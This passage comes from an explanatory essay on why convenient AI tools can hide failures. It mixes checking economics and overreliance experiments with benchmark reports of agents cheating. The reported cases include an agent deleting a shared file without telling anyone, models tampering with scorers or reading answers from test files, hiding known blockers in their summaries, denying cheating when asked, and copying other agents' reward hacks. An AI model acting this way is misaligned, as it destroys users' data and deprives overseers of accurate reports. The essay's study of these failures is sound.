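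Gans does derive too much adoption in an extension about organisations. A firm with a 6-metre limit will adopt the tool if it relies on the engineer's average of 5 metres, but its staff will then experience 6.8 metres. Workers may also delegate tasks to save effort when the firm would rather they did the work themselves. The first problem comes from a misleading benchmark and the second from a conflict of interest, so neither requires anyone to assume that a convenient tool is reliable.

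### When checking is worth the cost

After adopting a tool, a user still has to decide whether to check each output. Checking is worthwhile when

failure rate × chance of catching a failure × loss from a failure > cost of checking

Suppose an undetected error costs $100, a check costs $5, and a check catches 80% of failures. If the tool fails in 10% of tasks, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 = $8, more than the $5 it costs. At a failure rate of 4%, it saves only $3.20, so checking is not worthwhile. Checking breaks even at a failure rate of 5/(0.80 × 100), or 6.25%.

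| Failure rate | Decision | Escaped errors per 1,000 tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | 20 | 7 |
| 10% | Don't check | 100 | 10 |
| 4% | Check | 8 | 5.8 |
| 4% | Don't check | 40 | 4 |

When the tool's failure rate falls from 10% to 4%, the sensible user goes from checking everything to checking nothing. The number of escaped errors doubles from 20 to 40 per 1,000 tasks, but the cost per task falls from 7 to 4, because the extra errors cost 2 per task and dropping the checks saves 5. Work also becomes more convenient, since the user only has to accept the output. So a tool can become more reliable and more convenient while more of its mistakes reach use. Without checks, the failure rate would have to fall to 2% to bring escaped errors back down to 20 per 1,000.

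How much evidence a user needs before they stop checking depends on how much an escaped error costs. If it costs 100, the break-even failure rate is 6.25%. By the rule of three, 48 clean uses are enough to put the failure rate below that, if the user notices every failure. If an escaped error costs 10,000, the break-even rate is 0.0625% and the user needs 4,800 clean uses, even though the tool is just as convenient.

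*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation, in which a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. If redoing it costs 20 and succeeds nine times in ten, catching an error in the example above is worth 70 instead of 100, and the break-even failure rate rises to 8.9%. Workers in the model also choose whether to delegate and how hard to check. A slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, so behaviour may change suddenly as tools or skills improve.

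All this assumes that the user knows the failure rate. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model users who misjudge it. In their model, workers divide limited effort among projects and put less into each one the more highly they think of the AI. A larger AI always improves the joint result if workers judge it accurately, and improves it more slowly if they underrate it. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that a better AI makes the joint result worse over some range.

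The checking example can reproduce this effect. Suppose a tool's failure rate falls from 10% to 8%, but its impressed users believe it has fallen to 4%. They stop checking, although checking is still worthwhile at 8%. Escaped errors rise from 20 to 80 per 1,000 and the cost per task rises from 7 to 8, so the users are worse off with the better tool. Their mistaken belief supplies the explanation of overreliance that Gans's basic model lacks, and they could form it by inferring reliability from convenience. The models cannot show how often people make that mistake, or whether real users decide to approve outputs through a similar calculation.

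### When someone else bears the loss

A user has less reason to check when other people bear part of the loss. The retailer's customers, for instance, had no say in how carefully the developer read the code. Suppose the user bears 20 of the loss of 100 and other people bear the remaining 80. At a failure rate of 10%, a check reduces the user's average loss by only 1.6, which is less than the check costs. A self-interested user therefore stops checking, which lowers the user's average cost per task from 5.4 to 2. Other people's average loss per task rises from 1.6 to 8, and the combined cost rises from 7 to 10. The user would resume checking only if the failure rate exceeded 31%.

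The same incentive affects whose judgement prevails when the AI and the user disagree. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational user accepts the AI's answer whenever

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the user is right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a user working alone would be right 90% of the time, with an effort of 5. If the reward for success and the penalty for failure add up to 100, the user accepts the answers of an AI that is right 85% of the time. If they add up to only 20, the user accepts answers from an AI that is right 65% of the time. In both cases, the user may know that the AI is less accurate.

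Huang and colleagues apply this reasoning to workers and the institutions that employ them. The institution usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so a worker can sensibly choose to delegate without checking even when the institution would be better off with no AI at all. For workers who are poor at spotting errors, a more capable AI can widen the range of cases where this happens, because more of them choose to stop doing the task themselves. To show how one might fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues use 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched them in 15. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test of the theory.

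The work of checking can also fall on people other than the AI's user. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientist writing a paper sets out an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to work through it again. If the scientist skips a check that takes 5 units of effort and thirty readers each have to do it, the scientist saves 5 units and the readers spend 150. The scientist finds the AI convenient partly because the readers do the checking.

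Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow across the economy. Computing keeps making it cheaper to have AI do a task, while checking the result still takes human time. Firms then have a private reason to deploy systems nobody has verified, because they keep the gains and pass much of the risk on to others. This forecast comes from a theoretical model and depends on checking remaining expensive. Automated checks could weaken the argument, although Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

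Liability is the most direct remedy, since it shifts the loss back to the person who can prevent it. If the user in the example had to compensate the others in full, checking would again be worthwhile at any failure rate above 6.25%. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that people who fail to oversee an AI agent that causes harm may be liable for negligent supervision. But liability works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to its source, which is often difficult after a silent failure.

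### Paying people to keep checking

An employer might instead reward staff for accurate work, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for every correct output, and a check costs the reviewer 5 and catches 80% of errors. Checking changes the result only when the AI was wrong and the reviewer catches it, so the bonus must be at least 5/(0.80 × failure rate) to make checking worthwhile. That is 62.5 at a failure rate of 10%, 625 at 1% and 6,250 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays risk-neutral reviewers linearly for accuracy, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. It also shows that under more elaborate rules based only on accuracy, the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay never falls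 below zero. A large enough fine for each missed error would restore the incentive cheaply, but few reviewers could afford it.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who identified this problem and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. As the cost of vigilance rises, a rational firm may delay adopting the better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable tool that keeps its staff alert. In their research, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others is also preferable to AI that is uniformly reliable, because people can concentrate their checking where failures are likely. This agrees with Gans's result about seeing the pylons.

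Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and a reviewer catches 80% of them, a bonus of 125 pays an expected 5 per task, which covers the cost of checking each output however rarely the AI fails on its own. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. The employer must also remove every planted error that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the work.

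## Tests of how often current AI tools fail

Just as an employer can test reviewers by planting known errors, researchers can test AI tools by setting tasks whose correct outcome they know. They let the tool work without a person to correct it, then examine what it did. This lets them count failures that a user would never notice, though the result depends on which tasks they choose and how closely they look.

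### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user who only wanted the space would have found that agent quick and helpful.

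The table gives the share of runs in which some of the 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
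| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, yet people use all these models in much the same way, by typing a request and waiting for the result. If the models are about equally convenient, a user can't tell from convenience which ones fail less often. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, since the rates for two of Google's models differ almost eightfold. The rate for Anthropic's models fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but a user might notice only the new version number.

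Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck. An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%, but someone whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20%.

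The ranking also depends on the type of failure. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, says that across 15 prompt injection attacks, the probability of a takeover was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model. Google's newest models therefore resist attackers best but do worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest, so no single figure describes how reliable they are.

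Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also keeps the test items private so developers cannot train their models on them.

### Whether the work is good enough to pay for

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to measure the quality of AI agents' finished work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts a project as a success only if the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

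A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is remarkable progress, and anyone who stopped using agents after a bad experience in 2025 has reason to try again. Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional standard on almost six projects in ten. That rate can't be applied to its everyday answers, because the projects are much harder than most requests and a design slightly worse than a professional's may still be usable, especially if it costs far less. Many shortfalls would also be obvious to the client, who could ask for changes or hire someone else. But a person comparing two finished pieces of work could overlook a hidden fault and count the project as a success.

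### Failures that the tool leaves out of its report

Users of agents often read only the agent's summary of what it did. If the summary leaves out a failure that the agent encountered, these users won't know about it.

OpenAI tests for such omissions by checking what a model reports after something, such as a missing file, has blocked its work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced two models that scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models failed to mention the obstacle more often. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the models, covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Its overview, summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the obstacles as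 "known", so the models did not omit them out of ignorance.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to update its prices from a supplier's spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is missing, so the agent uses last year's prices and reports that the update is complete. An agent that stopped to ask for the file would be less convenient but more reliable.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A user's risk therefore depends on both the model and the product built around it. Someone who uses the same model through another company's program may not get those instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so a good result on one failure mode doesn't rule out a problem with another.

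Asking the tool whether it followed the rules may not help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to read the full reasoning and actions in each run, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

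### When a pass is not a solution

Cheating also inflates the scores that buyers use to compare tools. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. They solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The worst-affected model's score was about five times what it would have been with the cheating passes excluded. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answers from the test system's files.

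Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in a stricter version listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tests by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models an instruction increased cheating in some cases. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. OpenAI's success with added instructions in Codex therefore fits a broader pattern in which instructions make a failure less common but don't eliminate it.

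Some of what counts as cheating in such a test would not harm a user. A developer fixing a bug would usually be glad if the agent found a published solution. Taking the answer from the test system is more worrying, because the equivalent in ordinary work is writing code to pass the tests rather than to meet the customer's needs.

Estimates of how often AI tools cheat also depend on how people look for cheating. Earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and in 3.4% of successful runs. These figures are not directly comparable with 37.1%, because a share of all logs and a share of successes have different denominators, and the audits may have covered different models. NIST used an AI tool to review historical test records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but it warns that the tool may have missed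 some cases. It presents its figures as what the tool detected, not as a claim about how any model behaves.

### Why long tasks fail more often

Agents now take on jobs with many steps, and small failure rates accumulate. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete about one job in three without a mistake. To complete nine jobs in ten, it would need to get 99.5% of steps right.

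The same arithmetic shows how a tool can improve greatly on long jobs while feeling much the same on short ones. Suppose that a freelance project consists of 100 independent steps. An agent that completes 2.5% of projects would then succeed on 96.4% of steps, and one that completes 41.3% would succeed on 99.1%. Someone who made ten single-step requests would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures with the weaker agent and a 92% chance with the stronger one. Ten good answers would therefore be weak evidence of which agent had produced them, although the stronger one completes sixteen times as many projects.

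Real steps are not independent, partly because failures cluster in the harder jobs. If the agent never fails on half of its jobs and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half, its average over all steps is still 95%, but it completes 56% of its 20-step jobs, not 36%. Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that misunderstands a request may write both its code and its tests from that misunderstanding, and the tests will then pass.

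Agents that correct themselves do better than the simple formula predicts. Suppose that each step has a 4% chance of a visible error, such as a crash, and a 1% chance of a silent one. An agent that repairs every visible error will complete

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

of its 20-step jobs correctly, up from 36%. This is a real gain in reliability, but the user will probably overestimate it. Before, 56% of jobs contained a visible error, and now none do. Yet 18% of jobs contain a silent error, exactly as before. Self-correction removes the failures that would have annoyed the user and leaves the ones that the user is least likely to find. In practice, an agent will miss some visible errors, and a bad repair can turn a crash into a silent failure, as happened with the plagiarism detector that Trail of Bits described.

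Dependence is also a problem when several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Similar conditions among neighbours could explain part of that gap, but other experiments changed only what the agents saw. In those, nearly all agents copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected.

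The effect carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testing one agent alone may therefore tell a user little about how often a team of the same agents will fail. Having an AI reviewer reject a cheat doesn't fully solve the problem, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a rejection.

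### Whether the same request works twice

A user who gets a good result once may reasonably expect another from the same request. To test this, researchers have to run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs of a task, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in five runs, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. One success is enough for a demonstration, but not for a shop that needs the same job to succeed every night.

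Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 measures, including the measure of consistent outcomes described earlier, to 15 models released over 24 months, using two benchmarks. Accuracy improved considerably in that time, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The major developers' models had similar scores, so the problem was not limited to one company. The study appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI released any GPT-6 models, so its scores do not show how reliable the current generation is.

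A flat consistency score also doesn't mean that tools fail as often as they used to. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent and scores 1 on (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If a new version succeeds in 80% of runs, its score falls to 0.36, though any user would prefer the new version.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by changing something that should not affect the result. For example, they might ask the agent to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or reorder the fields in a database. They then divide the agent's accuracy after the change by its original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under rewording scores 0.75. A user who always phrases a request the same way would not notice that loss until a colleague who phrases it differently took over.

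Their measure of predictability comes closest to the problem of silent failure. The agent states its confidence c in each result, from 0 to 1, and researchers record the outcome y as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The score is

1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is right 80% of the time and always claims to be certain scores 0.80. If it always states 80% confidence, it scores 0.84. It is then more honest, but the user still can't tell which results to check. If it states 95% confidence in its correct results and 20% in its wrong ones, it scores 0.99. The agent fails equally often in all three cases, but in the last one the user can find every mistake by checking only the fifth of the results that have low confidence.

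### Code that works but is not secure

Security flaws are especially hard to notice in ordinary use. A login page can admit every customer with the right password and still let in an attacker who types a specially crafted line of text. Ordinary functional tests can miss this flaw because they check only that a program does what it should. A fair test of generated code therefore also needs to score security, by checking that the program refuses what it should not do.

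*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 44 sources, including security benchmarks and experiments with users. It included a failure mode only if at least two independent sources supported it. Four qualified, including security exposure and a gap between code that "appears to work" and code that "is correct". The review attributes the security exposure to models that tend to produce vulnerable code, combined with people who accept that code too confidently.

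Alenezi ties these failures to "vibe coding" rather than to AI assistance as such. In vibe coding, people accept code because of how the program behaves when they try it, without checking it against a specification. That is very close to inferring reliability from convenience, and trying out a login page will not reveal a flaw that only an attacker would trigger. Alenezi also cites a 73% reduction in security defects when developers gave the AI a fixed set of security rules. That could mean a drop from 100 defects to 27 or from ten to about three, so it supports using such rules without showing how secure the resulting code is. Since the review dates from July 2026, it can show that AI tools produce code that works but is insecure, but not how often the models released that autumn do so.

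### From test scores to ordinary use

None of these rates measures how often the tools fail in ordinary use. Researchers choose scenarios they expect to be revealing, so a test of cheating will contain far more opportunities to cheat than a normal working week.

Suppose that one ordinary task in 100 offers the same kind of opportunity to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, and that the models behave as they did in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra would then cheat in about one task in 12,500, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about one in 160. If both also failed in 3% of tasks for unrelated reasons, their total failure rates would be about 3.0% and 3.6%. Over 200 tasks, a user would encounter about six failures with GPT-6.2 Astra and seven with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference that chance could easily hide. An eightyfold difference in how often models cheat can therefore be almost undetectable in daily use, even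 though the cheating may cause serious harm, such as the loss of a company's files.

Tests can also make a tool look better than it is because they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. A tester who never considered customers without email addresses, for example, would have passed the retailer's merging function. Private test items, repeated runs and human audits make the scores more trustworthy, but the scenarios may still be unrepresentative.

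OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real work, this is better evidence about everyday coding than 25 invented scenarios. But it compares two models on one kind of failure, and the work of an AI company's engineers may differ a good deal from that of a small retailer.

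A firm can better estimate its own failure rate by rerunning the tool on a random sample of its past jobs and having someone check every result thoroughly. If 300 jobs produced no failures, the firm could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate for that kind of work is below 1%, provided the checker missed nothing.

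## Experiments on whether people notice a tool's mistakes

The harm a tool's failures do depends partly on the people who accept its output. Psychologists measure what share of failures people notice by planting mistakes in a tool's output and counting how many its users catch. Other experiments, some older than AI chatbots, examine why something easy or pleasant might seem safe.

### Why useful things seem safer

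People often judge a technology's risks by how much they like it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, called this mental shortcut the affect heuristic. They used it to explain why people who consider a technology more beneficial usually consider it less risky, even though actual risks and benefits probably increase together to some extent, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. People would judge technologies this way if they based both judgements on a single overall feeling.

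In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of the students had only five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. For a given item, the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they were unrelated. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared each student's ratings across items (−0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it), and it was borderline statistically significant.

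The second experiment more closely resembles inferring reliability from convenience. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student's passages covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits. Similarly, passages about high benefits lowered the students' estimates of risk.

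Many individual students did not follow the pattern. The passages changed the intended rating in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and mostly got the same result. Reading about high benefits lowered risk ratings by an average of 0.62 points out of ten. Reading about high risks lowered benefit ratings by 1.01, and reading about low risks raised them by 0.74. Reading about low benefits was expected to raise risk ratings but did not. The effect that matters most here, that high benefits make a technology seem safer, was therefore replicated, although it is modest.

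It is less certain that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that a change in feeling produced the change in ratings. People might instead reason that a very useful technology would have attracted the money and regulation needed to make it safe. The effect also may not carry over to coding agents, because reading a paragraph about natural gas is different from using an agent that saves an afternoon's work. If it does, a developer who enjoys the saved time will think the agent less likely to destroy data, although the time saved is almost no evidence about that risk.

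### Why smooth answers seem true

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009) tested whether it affects judgements of risk. Twenty students rated the harmfulness of ten invented food additives with twelve-letter names on a scale of 1 to 7. Five names were fairly easy to say, such as Magnalroxate, and five were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. The additives with hard names received an average rating of 4.12, compared with 3.70 for those with easy names. The gap was larger in a second group of 15 students, at 4.76 against 3.68, and these students also thought the additives with hard names were newer. Song and Schwarz concluded that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity, and treat familiar things as safe.

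Their third study helps separate this explanation from the affect heuristic. Thirty-five students rated amusement park rides from their names alone. Those who wanted to avoid feeling sick rated the rides with hard names as riskier than those with easy names (4.35 against 3.02). Those who wanted excitement rated the rides with hard names as more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). If fluency worked by making people like a ride, the rides with easy names should have seemed both safer and more exciting.

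These studies were tiny and used only ten made-up names, so they are poor support for a general claim about how people judge AI tools. The result has also not held up well. Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, found that it depended heavily on which names were used. The original additive names could still produce the effect, but newly invented ones did not, except in a final study where the names that were harder to pronounce also differed in length.

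Fluency may affect belief more dependably than it affects judgements of danger. Song and Schwarz cite earlier research in which people were more likely to accept a statement as true when it was easy to process. This makes some sense as a rule for judging other people, since someone who doesn't know the answer often hesitates or contradicts themselves. But a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so smoothness should hardly affect whether the reader believes the answer.

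### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested directly whether people notice when a chatbot misleads them. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Everyone answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

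Most participants had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to the questions. They could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It gave a short, confident explanation either way, so it was equally convenient to use whether it was right or wrong.

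The first experiment compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who did not. The table shows their accuracy and the results of the third experiment, in which some participants received payment and feedback.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

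In the first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the questions, and these averages include the cases where they didn't. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rejected about one wrong answer in five, the same rate as in the earlier example of a user with a trouble-free record.

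The 79.8% figure overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants got 54% of the questions wrong without the chatbot and 68.5% wrong when it gave them wrong answers. For many people, it confirmed a mistake they were already about to make, which may also be why they didn't notice its error. Mistakes that clash with what the user expects, such as a summary that names the wrong country, should be easier to catch. The mistake in the retailer's merging function was more like those on the test questions, because treating two equal email fields as a match seems right until someone thinks of blank fields.

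People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, their accuracy over all the questions was only about 51%. This was about five points higher than without the chatbot, while their confidence was nearly twelve points higher. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot, so using it does not seem to have shown them how often it failed.

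### Time limits, payment and feedback

People might miss errors because they are in a hurry. In the second experiment, 485 people took the test, about half of them with a limit of 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

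A correct chatbot thus helped people with little time the most, while a wrong one left them with almost no correct answers. But the time limit did not reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong, and even people with unlimited time followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they saw. Removing time pressure would therefore reduce the problem but leave most of it in place. The figures for frequent users also call for caution, because those people chose to rely on the chatbot and may have differed from the others to begin with.

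In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make 238 of 450 participants more careful by giving them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and by telling them immediately after each question whether they had been right. The share of wrong chatbot answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share of correct answers they followed also rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

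The group given payment and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Much of their improvement in the table appears to come from trying harder in general, because payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points on the question without a chatbot and by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with working alone, accuracy with a wrong chatbot was about 19 points lower in this group and about 12 points lower in the other. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

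Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The difference matters in practice because an employer can easily offer a bonus, but immediate and accurate feedback requires someone who already knows the right answer. A developer who accepts a silent failure gets no such feedback. Shaw and Nave also cite research in which people stopped using an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake, so people may trust a tool too little when its errors are obvious and too much when they are hidden.

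### Whether deferring is a mistake

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they accept that it is not always irrational. Their own numbers support that concession. If people used a chatbot exactly as they did in the first experiment, having one would improve their overall accuracy whenever it was right more than

(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

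of the time. Even the chatbot that was wrong on half the questions did its users more good than harm. One that was right nine times in ten would have raised their accuracy to about 67%. In that case, the same behaviour would have been too cautious, since anyone who copied every answer would have scored 90%.

People who do better on their own need a better tool to benefit from using it. For the participants with payment and feedback, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 53%. A tool that helps a novice can therefore make a careful expert perform worse, even if both use it for the same task and find it equally easy to use.

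Deferring to an AI can be sensible even after noticing something that looks wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a user who looks over its answers disagrees with 10% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the user will disagree with 95 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so the AI will be right in 79% of the disagreements. A user who always trusted their own judgement in these cases would reject almost four right answers for every wrong one.

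The disagreement is still useful because it raises the probability of an error from 5% to 21%, which may well justify a closer look. The checking model from economics implies that the case for looking closer grows with the loss at stake. A user can ignore the disagreement when choosing a restaurant, but a one in five chance of error is a very good reason to stop before running a command that would delete a database.

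Participants in these experiments also had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was rigged to fail half the time. If ChatGPT had usually been right when they used it before, it was reasonable to start by following it, and a few errors in an experiment don't show that their general policy was foolish. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

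Participants' confidence is harder to defend. In the third experiment, they rated their confidence after every question, before receiving any feedback, and on average they were as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. People who defer to a usually correct source can keep some doubt for important decisions only if they know they are deferring and don't count the answer as their own knowledge. Confidence was somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct, but it did not help people recognize the chatbot's errors.

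### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better tool gives its users less practice at finding mistakes. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported an experiment in which people looked for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before they report a target.

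If reviewers of AI output behaved in the same way, improving the tool would still reduce the number of errors they miss, but by less than the drop in the failure rate suggests. At a failure rate of 50%, 1,000 outputs contain 500 errors and the reviewers miss 35. At a rate of 1%, there are ten errors and they miss three. Missed errors become only about twelve times rarer, even though failures become fifty times rarer. The user's record of failures also becomes a little less informative, because the share that gets noticed falls from 93% to 70%.

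These percentages may not apply to reading code or a legal summary, which differs a good deal from scanning a picture. A reader can follow an argument line by line, and some mistakes will contradict something the reader knows. But readers face the same basic difficulty that Bainbridge described in control rooms, where long periods without trouble reduce the attention needed to detect it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. They concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. They explain both as problems of attention. People who rely on a system shift their attention to other work, often sensibly, and so may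 not take in contrary evidence even if they look straight at it.

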